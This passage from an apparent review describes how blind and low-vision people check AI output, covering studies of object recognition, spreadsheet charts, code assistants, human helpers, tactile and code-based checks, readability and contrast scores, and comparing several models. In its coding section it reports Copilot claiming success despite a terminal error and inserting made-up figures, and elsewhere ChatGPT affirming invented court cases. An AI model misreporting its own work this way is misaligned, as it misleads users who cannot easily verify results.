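Hong and Kacorri measured how well people catch errors when they can use most of these methods. They recruited 12 blind and low-vision people aged 32 to 70. Three were totally blind, five could perceive light and four were legally blind with some remaining sight. The researchers delivered the equipment to participants' homes and guided them by video call, while a camera in smart glasses recorded what they did.

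Each participant had 15 products, several of which feel alike: Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, two flavours of LaCroix sparkling water, two coffees, and jars of dill and oregano. The experimenter first went through the list. The participant then picked up an object at random, photographed it, heard the app name it, and said whether the name was right and how sure they were. They went through all 15 products twice, in a different order each time, for a total of 30 trials.

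The researchers built the app, URCam, for the study. It was an image classifier, which assigns a picture one of a fixed set of labels, and they trained it on 3,375 photographs that other blind people had taken of the same products. For each new photograph, it gave every label a share of its confidence, p. It answered "Don't know" if its confidence score was below 0.4 or if the entropy of the shares, −Σ p log p, was above 2.0. Entropy is zero when one label has all the confidence and rises as the confidence spreads over more labels.

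Participants had to keep taking photographs until the app named something. They heard "Don't know" 216 times, and in 119 cases they turned the object to show another side. They moved the camera to another side 29 times and moved the object to another place 23 times. They tried again without changing anything only 10 times. None of them had expertise in machine learning, yet nearly all their changes were sensible. When the app gave a wrong name, they had no cue to take a better picture.

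The app answered correctly about 76% of the time. This table shows how the average participant judged its answers. The totals are slightly below 30 because the published averages leave out a few trials.

| Average number of trials per participant | Participant accepted the name | Participant rejected the name |
|---|---|---|
| App was right | 21.83 | 0.83 |
| App was wrong | 3.67 | 3.17 |

On average, participants caught 49% of the errors, though this varied widely from person to person. Their checking was still useful, because about 23% of all the names in the table were wrong but only 14% of the names they accepted were. When they rejected a name, they were right about four times out of five.

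Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. They were certain or very certain in 90% of cases where they accepted a correct name and 84% of cases where they accepted a wrong one. Eight of the 12 said errors weren't hard to identify. People can't count the errors they miss, so someone who catches half of all errors may feel they catch nearly all of them.

Participants didn't catch more errors when they went through the products a second time. They caught 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference small enough to be chance. They decided faster, in 4.2 seconds on average instead of 6.8, and were less certain. Some had noticed contradictions. One realised there was a mistake only when the app called both cans of LaCroix apricot. Another lost confidence when the app gave the same object a different name the second time, but she couldn't tell from this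 which name was right.

The catch rate depends heavily on the choice of objects. One participant easily rejected a mix-up between diced tomatoes and chicken broth, because broth is more liquid. Nobody could tell Coca-Cola from Diet Coke that way. Products with fewer lookalikes would probably have produced a higher catch rate.

The study may also overstate how many errors people catch in daily life. Participants knew all the possible answers and had been told to look for mistakes. In the interviews beforehand, they described 20 cases in which one of them regularly used a particular app. In nine of those cases, the participant said they never verified the app's output. One said of Seeing AI, "if it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it."

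URCam was also much simpler than current tools. Multimodal models are far better at identifying products from clear photographs, so a user today would meet fewer errors of this kind. But these models give longer answers with more details to check, which Hong and Kacorri expect will make errors harder to detect. They also cite an earlier speech recognition experiment in which people without visual cues overlooked more than half of the errors, which suggests the problem isn't limited to recognising objects.

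### Checking AI's work on spreadsheets

The 2026 study by Perera and colleagues tested newer tools on harder work. Twelve blind screen reader users, 11 of them totally blind, did spreadsheet tasks with an AI tool of their choice, most often ChatGPT. Some analysed inflation in 162 countries from 2013 to 2023 and made a chart. Others had to add formulas and conditional formatting (which colours a cell according to its value) to a marksheet for 100 students. Sessions lasted about two hours, and the researchers watched through screen sharing.

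According to a published summary of the study, participants checked in five ways:

- They inspected the spreadsheet with their screen reader and Excel's own features, such as sorting, searching and filtering cells by colour.
- They questioned the same AI, asked for its code or reasoning, or started a new chat so that its earlier answer would not influence the next one.
- They gave the output to a different AI. Nine of the 12 did this, especially for visual tasks, using tools such as Be My AI and Picture Smart, the image describer in JAWS.
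- They turned to sighted people, or said they would. All but one said they would want this for visual tasks.
- They compared the result with what they already knew about the data.

All the participants checked the AI's output and said they never fully trusted it, but they missed roughly half of the visual errors. Of the 18 errors the researchers observed, 15 were in visual tasks. Some charts were missing or cut off, contained wrong data points or had the same legend twice. Some cells had the wrong colour or none.

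The methods suit some of these errors better than others. Filtering by colour shows which cells are red, so a user can compare them with the marks that should be red, but it can't reveal that part of a chart lies outside its frame. An image describer might detect that, but participants could give it only a screenshot, so it couldn't describe anything off the screen.

Some checks made participants more confident in wrong results. Participants sometimes took agreement between several chats or models as confirmation when the models had made the same mistake. They also put more trust in accessible tools from well-known companies, and one participant admitted to agreeing with such a tool even when the data was wrong. A tool that works smoothly with a screen reader is easier to check, but its numbers can still be wrong.

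There were only 15 visual errors, so each one changes the share that participants missed by almost seven percentage points. The similar result in Hong and Kacorri's study is partly a coincidence, since the tasks and tools were so different. Neither study had a sighted group doing the same tasks, so they can't show how many errors sighted people would have missed. Both show that people can miss many errors even when they are actively checking.

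### Supervising code assistants

Program code is text that a screen reader can read in full, which ought to make it easier to check than a chart. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era*, studied 16 programmers who use screen readers, 13 of them blind and three with low vision. Each did a programming task with GitHub Copilot and then used Copilot in their own work for two weeks. Copilot's "agent mode" can edit several files and run commands by itself, leaving the programmer to supervise.

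Participants spent more time reviewing Copilot's output than on any other activity, nearly 12 minutes of a session that averaged about an hour. They had to listen to changes one after another, with new, deleted and unchanged lines mixed together, and remember what they had just heard. One lost track of how many changes he still had to review. A user of a different assistant, Cline, found its responses so awkward to read that he often accepted the changes first and tested the code afterwards, which made it harder for him to notice what had changed.

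Participants noticed some errors only because a researcher stepped in. In one session, Copilot reported success while the terminal, the window that shows command results, displayed an error. The participant didn't look there until the interviewer pointed it out. Two others asked Copilot to copy results from the terminal into a report, and it inserted made-up figures. After a reminder from the researchers, they spent a long time switching between windows to compare the numbers. One said, "How can we verify it? It can lie."

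In these cases, the user could read the correct information, but it was in a different window and nothing prompted them to go there. Chen and colleagues suggest that assistants automatically compare the copied text with its source, which would address this kind of error without requiring the user to see anything.

Running the code usually exposes a call to a function that doesn't exist, but it may not expose a wrong assumption about the data. One participant's program ran without trouble even though Copilot had made an unstated choice about whether to import the data by row or by column. She found the mistake only by carefully reading the code.

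Participants also found ways to reduce how much they had to check. During the first session, they used agent mode more than the other modes. Two weeks later, 12 of 15 said they often used "ask mode", which does not change files without confirmation, and 10 said they often used agent mode. Several liked to discuss a plan before letting Copilot change their files. Chen and colleagues didn't measure what share of errors participants caught, so it is unclear how much these habits helped.

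### Asking another person

A sighted person can look at the whole picture and may notice a problem nobody asked about. They can also look again and say when they are unsure. Dey and colleagues add that a person is accountable for a mistake in a way an app isn't. Their participants were happy to use AI to draft emails or presentations but preferred a person for financial and medical information and for finding their way.

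A weakness of this division is that the user must know in advance which questions are important. If the app describes a final demand for payment as an advertisement, the user has no reason to show the letter to anyone.

Tang and colleagues' participants said that few sighted people describe things well unless they are familiar with blindness. Some describe whatever strikes them, in no clear order, and others are confusingly precise about details that don't matter. One participant asks her mother about colours, her father about cars and an artist friend about art. AI descriptions sometimes included details that sighted people had overlooked, such as a small mark on a wall or a blurred bird in a photograph of an aeroplane.

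BLV people can ask a stranger to look at a picture after the AI has described it, either by calling a Be My Eyes volunteer or by using Aira, a paid service with trained staff. Many of Tang and colleagues' participants hesitated to call a volunteer because they couldn't predict how good the help would be and didn't want to start again with a stranger after putting effort into the AI. Some had also met volunteers or other sighted people who were anxious around blind people or assumed they could do very little. As a result, many called only when the benefit was clear, for instance to find one thing in a large space.

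Trained staff can make mistakes too. One of Tang and colleagues' participants recalled an online post by someone who had asked an Aira agent to check an AI description of a photograph. The agent agreed that it showed a person's hands on a braille book. When the writer shared the picture with a group, it turned out to look more like a sheet of candy buttons, small dots of sugar on paper. This is a second-hand account of one case, but it suggests that it is safer to ask helpers what they see before telling them the AI's answer, because they may be inclined to agree with it.

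At work, the main drawbacks of asking for help are lost time and possible harm to one's reputation. A blind software professional interviewed by Cha and colleagues said that each request takes up two people's paid time, and that asking gets harder with every request. Others do as much as they can with AI and ask only when they really need help, so that colleagues will be more willing to give it. Asking can also reveal a disability. The same professional has clients who don't know he is blind, and he prefers to keep it that way.

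Privacy can be a reason to choose either a person or an AI. Some of Dey and colleagues' participants would rather show personal matters to an app than to someone they know. But using the app means giving a company a photograph, and users can't easily find out what the company does with it. One participant used to be wary of photographing cards but now does it more, because "convenience kind of wins". A person can also help a user keep private details out of the photograph. A man interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues asked his father where to point the camera on a utility bill so that the app would read the amount due without capturing his account number.

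People can also make human help less burdensome by giving the helper a smaller job. One of Tang and colleagues' participants lets Be My AI describe everything, listens to the description on his screen reader, which speaks much faster than a person could, and then asks a volunteer about a specific detail. A programmer in Chen and colleagues' study reviews the code for a user interface himself, has Copilot inspect screenshots, and asks a sighted colleague to look at the interface only when he thinks it is ready. The colleague can then spend their time on the visual faults that the programmer can't check himself. However, a helper who looks at only one detail may miss an error elsewhere.

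Blind people with software problems can ask other screen reader users in online forums. These users know the technology, but the answers can be hard to sort through. Kodandaram and colleagues (2026) describe a discussion about an email program. A possible solution came first, and important caveats and conflicting replies appeared only several posts later, after messages on other topics. A blind reader who stops at the first answer may miss them.

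Deaf and hard-of-hearing people also rely on others to check for errors. Alharbi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues of sound recognition systems, which alert users to sounds around them. Participants identified false alarms by asking hearing people they trusted. Users can easily check some alerts themselves, for example by answering the door to see if anyone rang. A missed sound is harder to discover because no alert prompts a check, so the user may need a hearing person to mention it.

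### Using answers that may be wrong

Tang and colleagues found that many people don't try to determine whether each answer is correct. The researchers use the term "everyday uncertainty" for scepticism towards AI, human helpers and information in general. People with this attitude treat an answer as provisional and look for uses where its likely errors are acceptable.

One participant uses AI descriptions to choose photographs to post online. He needs to know whether a picture shows people or scenery, so it doesn't matter if the AI gets the type of palm tree wrong. He also asks ChatGPT to outline articles, but always reads the article afterwards. Another participant asks Gemini about government policy. He estimates that half of its links are wrong or dead, so he ignores them and searches Google for the useful keywords.

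Users sometimes check an answer later. The blind researcher on the team used ChatGPT to learn the parts of a roof before talking to a repair person. He asked how the parts fitted together and tested his understanding by comparing the overhanging edge to the brim of a hat. A few days later, talking to the repair person helped him refine what he had learned. Any mistake in ChatGPT's explanation would have done little harm in the meantime.

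This is a reasonable way to save effort, and it helps explain why people who distrust AI still use it so much. It works when a rough answer is enough or when the user will have a chance to correct the answer before it causes harm. Neither condition applies to a person who needs to know the dose on a medicine label. One participant said he never uses these tools for anything important.

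## Checking through a second accessible form: touch, data, code and measurements

A blind person can test a telephone number an app reads out by dialling it. A chart or drawing can't be tested this way, but it often exists in another form that a blind person can read or touch. Glazko and colleagues called for more of these "complementary accessible representations" for tasks where checking an output takes the same help as producing it. For example, a blind designer could occasionally print a tactile copy of a diagram or screen layout.

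A complementary representation is a second form of the same content. It works as a check if it meets three conditions:

- The user can perceive it and make sense of it.
- It comes from the artefact itself (the chart, picture or document) and not from the AI's account of the artefact.
- It would be different if the error in question were there.

In *Touching or Chatting*, He, McCracken and colleagues (2026) taught 12 blind or low-vision people two kinds of chart common in science: violin plots, which show how values spread out within a group, and clustered heatmaps, which are grids of coloured cells with similar rows and columns placed together. Each participant learned one kind with a 3D-printed example, written instructions and a chatbot running on GPT-5.2, and the other kind without the printed example. They then explored new data through a written description and the chatbot. Participants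 found that having touched an example helped them understand the new data, and that text and the chatbot alone worked poorly for spatial questions. The prints were general examples, so participants couldn't use them to find mistakes in a particular chart, but knowing how a kind of chart is laid out gives readers a better idea of what to ask about one.

Elavsky and Bearfield (2025), in *Playing telephone with generative models*, show what can happen when the second form is made from the AI's own description. They asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a bar chart of the money lost to different kinds of theft in the United States. A fresh chat then drew a new chart from the description alone, and they repeated both steps. The original chart put wage theft at ">19" billion dollars because its source gave only a lower limit, but ChatGPT's redrawn chart showed 19.1. In Claude's last version, burglary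 had risen from 4.1 to 4.5 billion and robbery from 0.34 to 0.5 billion. This was a demonstration with one chart, not a systematic test, but a tactile print of either redrawn chart would have felt plausible to a blind reader despite its wrong numbers.

A second form can also be accessible and independent of the AI but not reveal the error. For example, a screen reader reads a chart's data table the same way whether or not the chart's legend covers one of the bars.

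The same conditions apply to people with other access needs. Suppose a deaf video editor adds an AI-generated voice to a film. The editing program draws a waveform directly from the recording, which shows whether a passage is silent or too quiet but not whether the voice mispronounced a name.

### Five checks on a bar chart

Suppose a blind analyst at a housing charity asks an AI model for a bar chart of repair requests in four districts over two years. The chart has three faults. The model swapped two digits, so the 2025 bar for the Docks district shows 210 instead of 120. The label for the last district, Northern Villages, runs off the edge of the picture. The colour legend for the years covers the top of the tallest bar.

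The analyst could look for these faults in five places. The entries below follow from how each format works, not from an experiment.

| Check | Wrong number | Cut-off label | Legend over a bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source table alone | No | No | No |
| Plotting code, compared with the table | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Sizes and positions in the chart file | Yes | Yes, if a program measures the text | Yes |
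| Tactile print of the picture | Only if the error is large | Only if the print keeps the label as drawn | Usually |
| AI description of the picture | Often | Unreliable | Unreliable |

The analyst can use a screen reader to read the source table cell by cell, and the table gives the correct figure of 120. But the table existed before the chart and stays the same even if the AI draws the chart badly. To find an error in the chart, the analyst needs to compare the table with something derived from the chart itself.

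Other accessible forms of the data have the same limitation. *Skeleton* (2026) describes several, including sonification, which turns data into sound, and structures that let a screen reader user move through a chart's data instead of hearing one fixed description. *MAIDR* (2024) reports that a system combining a refreshable tactile display with other modes helped 11 blind people interpret four kinds of statistical chart accurately. These are good ways to learn what the data show, but if they draw on the correct table, the analyst will hear or feel 120 while sighted colleagues see a bar of 210.

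The plotting code that produced the picture is also text, so the analyst can read it. If the AI typed the numbers into the code, the analyst can find the 210 there and compare it with the table. The analyst can also find out from the code if the program read the wrong column. The code is much less useful for checking layout. One line may put the legend in the top right corner, and an analyst who knows that the tallest bar is on the right can suspect that the two overlap. But the code doesn't usually give the width of a label, which depends on the font and is calculated only when the program draws the picture.

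What the chart file can reveal depends on its format. A PNG file contains only coloured dots. An SVG file describes the picture as text, with coordinates for each shape, so a short program can work backwards from the shapes to the data. If the vertical axis runs from 0 to 300 requests and is 240 units tall, a bar 168 units tall stands for

168 × 300 / 240 = 210 requests.

The table gives 120, so the chart is wrong. The coordinates also reveal layout faults. If a label ends 465 units from the left of a picture that is 440 units wide, its last 25 units are missing. If the file gives only the label's starting point, the program has to calculate the label's width from the font. The program finds overlaps by comparing the areas that shapes occupy. Suppose the tallest bar runs from 330 to 370 units across and from 0 to 224 up, while the legend runs from 340 to 420 across and from 195 to 235 up.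 They overlap from 340 to 370 across and from 195 to 224 up, so the legend covers most of the bar's top.

This is the most thorough of the five checks, but someone has to write the program. An analyst who asks an AI model to write it can first test the program on a chart with a deliberate fault, such as a label moved past the edge.

The analyst could also print the picture on swell paper, on which black lines rise when heated. They would probably feel the legend's outline crossing the tallest bar. They could tell a bar of 210 from one of 120 by touch, though probably not from one of 205. Raised print letters are hard to read by touch, so whoever prepares the print usually replaces the labels with braille. That person may type out "Northern Villages" in full and correct the fault without noticing it.

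An AI description of the picture could mention all three faults or none of them. Models can also correct mistakes without saying so. The theft chart misprinted the Economic Policy Institute's initials as "EPF", and Claude's first description simply gave the institute's correct name. Similarly, a model might read "Northern Vill" and report "Northern Villages", hiding a fault the analyst needs to know about. When Elavsky and Bearfield finally asked for a description for a blind person, both models left out significant details and attributed the data to an invented "Economic Policy Foundation".

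A description may also take its numbers from accompanying text instead of the picture. *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* found that adding the picture to a data table or other background text did not consistently make models' numbers more accurate. Agreement with the source data rose by 0.4 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and fell by 4.8 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model given both might therefore repeat the 120 from the table and overlook the bar at 210. To find out what the picture shows, the analyst should give the model only the picture.

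### From text to image and back

A picture generated from a written request has no source table, but the user can still compare it with the request. Huh, Peng and Pavel (2023), in *GenAssist*, built a system that helps BLV creators do this. The image generator Midjourney produces four candidate pictures for each request, and GenAssist turns them back into text:

1. The language model GPT-4 breaks the request into questions. For "a young chef is cooking dinner for his parents", it asks whether there is a chef, how old the chef is, whether the chef is cooking and whether the parents are there.
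2. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, answers each question for each picture.
3. GenAssist adds a fixed set of questions about things the user may not have mentioned, such as the setting, the lighting and whether the picture is a photo or a drawing. BLIP-2 and two other image-recognition models answer them.
4. GPT-4 summarises how the pictures are alike and how they differ. The answers go into tables that a screen reader can navigate, with a row for each question and a column for each picture.

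For the chef, the tables show that one picture has a grown man instead of a child and another leaves out the parents.

Twelve blind or low-vision creators compared GenAssist with a simpler interface that gave them a caption, a list of objects and a way to ask questions. On a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), they rated GenAssist 1.5 and the simpler interface 3.6 for understanding the differences between ready-made pictures. When they generated their own pictures, five of them revised their request with GenAssist, but none did with the other interface. One had asked for a woman in a kitchen where the food "is smoking". She learned from the summary that the woman was smoking instead, and changed the word to "smoldered". The creators felt better informed with GenAssist and could act on what they learned, but these results don't show how many faults remained in the pictures they chose.

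The models that describe the pictures make errors of their own, which limits this method. In a test with 80 pictures, GenAssist correctly answered 92.8% of the questions based on the request. But it flagged only five pictures as badly generated, and named the right kind of fault in three of them. In one set, a human describer noted errors in the fingers or clothing in all four pictures. GenAssist is therefore better at detecting that something the user asked for is missing than that something is malformed.

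Participants noticed some errors when the tables contradicted each other. For example, the summary described a woman as walking while another row described her as dancing. Without such a conflict, they had no warning of an error. One participant wanted a picture of a stressed woman and rejected a candidate because GenAssist described her as happy, though her expression was neutral.

Questions can also lead a model to invent things. With the simpler interface, a participant asked where the lollipop was in a picture that had none, and BLIP-2's answer placed it in a man's mouth. GenAssist's questions might lead to similar mistakes, since they name the things the user hopes to find. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes than BLIP-2. The round trip wouldn't have helped the analyst with the bar chart, because Huh and colleagues did not design GenAssist for charts or diagrams.

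### Exploring pictures and shapes by touch

ImageExplorer (2022) lets blind people move a finger over a picture on a touchscreen and hear what is in each place. According to Kim and colleagues, exploring pictures this way made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors than reading captions did. Users can test a caption against the locations of objects. For example, a caption about a man holding a dog sounds doubtful if the dog is in the opposite corner from the man. But the smooth screen gives no information about the picture by touch, and the spoken labels come from image-recognition software, so the user is still exploring an AI account of the picture. Scepticism also helps only if users doubt wrong captions more than right ones.

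With a 3D-printed object, the user can feel the shape itself. But printing a new copy after every change is slow, which is one reason researchers are interested in descriptions of 3D models. In a 2026 study with clay, Kim and colleagues tested descriptions that were close to the best case, since they contained no false statements and covered every part that sighted describers had identified. Even so, one participant made a dragon without claws because the description hadn't mentioned any.

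The clay copies revealed misunderstandings that the participants could not detect. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and a sighted researcher scored each copy on its separate parts and on how they fitted together. Two of the ten participants rated their confidence at 7 for both of their models, but the researcher gave them the lowest score, 1, on every measure. The researcher's scores partly reflect skill with clay, and only one person assigned them. Kim and colleagues used the confidence ratings mainly to start a conversation, so the ratings don't measure how common overconfidence is. But the results suggest that people can be given an accurate description and still be confident in a mistaken idea of the shape.

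Kim and colleagues distinguish four ways a description can fail. It can contain a false statement, leave out something relevant, express a fact in terms the listener misunderstands, or contain information the listener never reaches. Comparing each statement with the object catches only false statements. Several participants partly addressed misunderstandings by restating a feature in their own words and asking whether they had it right. A person could also compare a clay copy with a printed original by touch, if an original were available.

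*A11yShape* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a 3D model to blind and low-vision programmers as code, a list of parts and sub-parts, and an AI description based on the code and on images from six sides. The system works with a screen reader, and selecting a part in one form also selects it in the others. After a tutorial, four blind and low-vision programmers made 12 models that met their own expectations, but they left faults in some of them. On one helicopter, the propellers were not properly joined to the body and the supports cut into it.

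One participant judged 3D models from the AI descriptions and called this "indirect verification". Another became less trusting when the AI gave different counts of the same objects. The code held more exact information but was hard to use. For example, if the code puts the top of a helicopter's body at a height of 10 mm and the bottom of its propeller at 12 mm, there is a 2 mm gap between them. A programmer can read both numbers with a screen reader but has to know which ones to compare, and the arithmetic gets much harder when parts are tilted or rotated. A program could calculate the gap and report it in words, without an AI model describing the picture.

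### Readability, contrast and accessibility scores

A measurement gives one property of an artefact as a number, which a screen reader can read in a second. Glazko and colleagues suggested measurements as a faster alternative to examining a result directly, but warned that the measurements have to reflect what disabled people want.

Their character Sam, who is autistic, worried that messages to colleagues sounded wordy and anxious, so GPT-4 rewrote them in a confident and concise tone. Sam could read the new messages but found it hard to tell how they would come across, and ran both versions through Grammarly, a writing checker, which rated the new ones as clearer and more engaging. The score did not settle the question, because trusted peers who saw both versions often preferred the originals and called the new ones "robotic". Sam still preferred the AI's versions, because working through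 messages with the AI gave Sam more confidence than writing alone.

Readability scores leave out meaning altogether. A widely used one, the Flesch reading-ease score, is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

A higher score means easier text. "Take two tablets a day" and "Take ten tablets a day" get the same score. "Do not take it with milk" scores about one point higher without the word "not". Someone who asks an AI model to simplify a medicine leaflet could therefore see the score improve because of a dangerous mistake.

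Contrast ratios are more reliable because they measure something simpler. The formula is (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05), where L₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, each from 0 to 1. Black text on white has a ratio of 21. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard, require at least 4.5 for ordinary text at the level that most institutions adopt. The blind analyst can calculate the ratio for a chart's labels from their colour codes, but this does not detect labels that run off the edge of the picture.

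Measurements can also expose an AI model's false claims about its own work. Ruby, a student in the vignettes, asked GPT-4 for an accessible chart of fruit consumption, but the chart used inaccessible colours. When Ruby asked for colours suited to colour-blind readers, GPT-4 chose mostly yellow, amber and green. Ruby put both versions through an online colour-blindness simulator, and the new one looked worse. A blind chart-maker could not use this check because the simulator produces another picture, but a program that calculated how different the simulated colours are would give them a number.

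While preparing slides for a class, Jun asked GPT-4 to look for accessibility problems. It first gave generic advice, such as adding captions to videos, although the slides had no videos. After Jun pasted in the slides' code, it found real faults, including a missing image description and poor contrast. But it missed many buttons that had no label for screen readers, even though its earlier advice had included labelling buttons. Someone who had asked only for advice might have assumed that the model could apply it.

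Automatic accessibility checkers apply fixed rules, so they find problems such as missing labels more consistently. They can confirm that an image has a description but not that the description fits the image. *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials* (Amado-Salvatierra, 2026) cites a comparison on scholarly PDFs in which automated tools disagreed with experts most often about reading order and table structure. Judging either requires understanding how a page is organised, and both matter a great deal to someone who hears the page one item at a time.

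High scores can also be easy to get when the AI is given the criteria. In a first trial of the protocol, teaching materials made with ordinary prompts averaged 24.2% on a list of accessibility criteria. When the prompts included accessibility requirements, the average rose to 96.7%. The trial used one model, one evaluator, and one example of each kind of material for each type of prompt. The prompts and the scoring both drew on WCAG, so the result shows that a model can follow such a list when asked, but not that disabled students could learn from the materials. Amado-Salvatierra points out that an infographic can have a complete text description and still be too crowded for some readers to follow.

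### Tools for double-checking

*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "co-audit tools" for tools that help people check AI output directly, and describes two that Microsoft researchers built for spreadsheets. One translates AI-written code into plain steps. If a user asks for average monthly sales, for example, the tool shows that the code divides the sales column by 12. A user whose figures cover only seven months can spot the mistake without reading any code.

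The other tool, ColDeco, splits a calculation into intermediate columns and groups rows that behave alike. In one example, a program was supposed to turn names into initials, and the grouping separated the rows where the result was wrongly missing. A screen reader user could save a lot of time by listening to a row or two from each group instead of the whole sheet.

Gordon and colleagues warn against relying on a model to check its own output. They describe a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real. It replied that they were, the lawyer filed them, and a judge imposed a fine. They also recommend using existing tools for checking human work, such as debuggers for spreadsheet formulas.

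Some of their other assumptions depend on sight. For example, they say that a person can usually judge an AI-generated image at a glance, but that several hundred lines of code are hard to judge. The reverse is true for Jay, the blind developer who could read his plotting code but not see his chart. They also recommend visual aids and coloured highlighting, which would need an equivalent in text or sound.

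GenAssist, A11yShape and EditScribe (2024) all fit the definition of a co-audit tool and work with a screen reader. EditScribe gives blind people several kinds of written feedback so that they can check their edits to an image. All three tools rely heavily on AI descriptions. A co-audit tool for the housing analyst could instead measure the chart file and report in plain text that Docks is 120 in the table and 210 in the chart, and that the legend covers part of a bar. It should also list the faults it looked for, so that the analyst doesn't take "no problems found" to cover labels the tool never measured. Gordon and colleagues worry that people will rely too much on tools whose coverage is unclear.

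## Comparing answers from several models or several runs

A blind user can't check a description of a kitchen shelf photograph the way the housing analyst could check a chart, because the photograph has no data table or plotting code behind it. Many blind people switch between apps to compare descriptions, but this is slow. Researchers have built software that collects several answers and points out where they differ.

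Disagreement between answers is a useful warning because a factual question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Models that can read the date on a packet will all give the same date, while models that are guessing will probably give different ones. But two correct descriptions may also differ, because one says "sofa" and the other "couch", or because only one mentions the lamp. Two models can also make the same mistake, and their agreement then gives the user false confidence.

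### Four ways to get a different answer

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) lists four ways to get answers that may differ: running the same model again, rewording the question, asking a different model or using a different photograph.

Two runs of the same model can give different answers because the model picks each piece of text partly at random from several likely continuations. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that was asked several times what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes gave the correct target, a mutation called KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different one, KRAS G12D. An answer that changes from run to run like this is probably a guess.

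Rewording the question can also change the answer. When Chen and colleagues asked Gemini whether the clothes in a picture matched, it said they "don't really match". When asked whether the clothes went well with each other, it called them "a fairly standard casual combination". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear under some rewording from errors that recur whatever the wording. Comparing answers to reworded questions can reveal only the first kind. The new question shouldn't suggest an answer, since a model may then invent the thing it mentions, as BLIP-2 did with the lollipop.

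Models have different weaknesses, so one may read a label that another misreads. A different photograph can show a hidden word, but even trivial changes to a picture can affect the answer. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, found that models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often failed when a picture shifted by a few pixels or a question changed in harmless ways. Answers that stayed the same were far more likely to be right. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, changed at least one answer for 37.6% of images when they were altered in ways that kept their meaning, such as rotation.

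Asking a model about the same chart drawn in different styles may improve accuracy more than asking repeatedly about one version. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested this with 1,050 charts, each drawn in eight styles from the same data so that the right answer never changed. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a single answer was right 64.4% of the time, as was the majority answer from eight runs on one picture. The majority answer across the eight styles was right 70.1% of the time. Across the three models tested, using eight styles was 4.8 to 6.3 percentage points more accurate than repeated runs.

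Agreement across chart styles was also a better guide to which answers were right than agreement across repeated runs. It scored about 0.10 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one. Most of the useful variation came from switching between two plotting programs, and changing colours or fonts made little difference. The charts were synthetic, and the models were small ones from 2024 and early 2025. A blind reader also can't usually redraw someone else's chart. Taking a new photograph is the nearest substitute, but the study doesn't show whether it works as well.

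### Merging nine descriptions into one

Chen and colleagues built a prototype that asks for several descriptions and compares them for the user. By default, it works as follows:

1. The user uploads a picture and asks a question. The prototype sends both to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro three times each, which produces nine descriptions.
2. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits each description into atomic facts, which are small claims that make sense by themselves, such as "the shirt is red".
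3. Gemini groups the facts about the same thing. "A red shirt" and "a crimson top" count as the same claim, while "an orange shirt" joins the group as a conflicting one.
4. Gemini merges each group into a sentence, with "or" between conflicting versions and a note of how many runs support each. It arranges the sentences under short headings that a screen reader user can move between.
5. Gemini then writes a shorter summary of what the models agree on, where they disagree and what only one of them mentions.

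The user can read the nine original descriptions, the merged description or the summary. The merged sentence below shortens an example from the paper, and the other rows show how the same facts would appear in the other two forms.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| List of nine descriptions | "The coffee table has a marble top." "The coffee table has a glass top." "The coffee table has a wooden top." Six more follow. |
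| Merged description | "The coffee table has a marble (56%) or glass (33%) or wood (11%) top." |
| Summary | Agreements: there are two white chairs. Disagreements: GPT describes the tabletop as marble and Claude as glass, while Gemini says marble twice and wood once. Unique mentions: only GPT mentions books, and only Gemini mentions a television. |

The percentages show how many descriptions support each version, not how likely it is to be right. Five of the nine descriptions mention marble, but they come from only two models, so they are weaker evidence than five independent descriptions. Users can replace the percentages with counts for each model, such as "3 of 3 GPT", which make it easier to notice when agreement comes from only a few models. They can also choose phrases such as "poorly supported", or hide the support information.

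Gemini can introduce new mistakes when it merges the descriptions, such as treating two different chairs as one. It is also instructed to state each agreement in a single common form, for example "the shirt is blue" instead of "blue, possibly cyan". This keeps the summary short but removes a sign of uncertainty that a listener might have used. Listeners can still go through the original descriptions.

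### What users noticed

Chen and colleagues tested the prototype with 15 BLV people, nine of them totally blind and six with some light perception. They chose nine difficult pictures. Three were hard for models to interpret, such as a map covered in numbers. Three were poor photographs, and three raised questions of taste, such as whether an outfit matched.

Each participant heard a single description for three of the pictures, the list of nine for another three, and the merged description with its summary for the rest. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable, including claims that were probably false or couldn't be confirmed from the picture, and opinions. The researchers then looked at each picture to check the claims that participants had flagged as false or unconfirmed.

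| | Single description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |
| Correct flags for false or unconfirmed claims | 18 of 23 (78%) | 69 of 86 (80%) | 91 of 104 (88%) |

Participants flagged nearly five times as many claims with the merged description or the summary as with a single description. The share of correct flags didn't fall, so they weren't simply doubting everything. The merged description and the summary did slightly better than the list on both measures, but statistical tests confirmed an increase in flags only when each was compared with the single description.

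These results don't show what share of the errors participants found. The table gives the number of claims flagged, and someone who flagged two may have found both errors or only two of ten. Nine descriptions also contain more claims than one description does, and so probably more errors, which may explain part of the increase. The results therefore aren't comparable with the 49% of errors that participants caught in Hong and Kacorri's test with household products.

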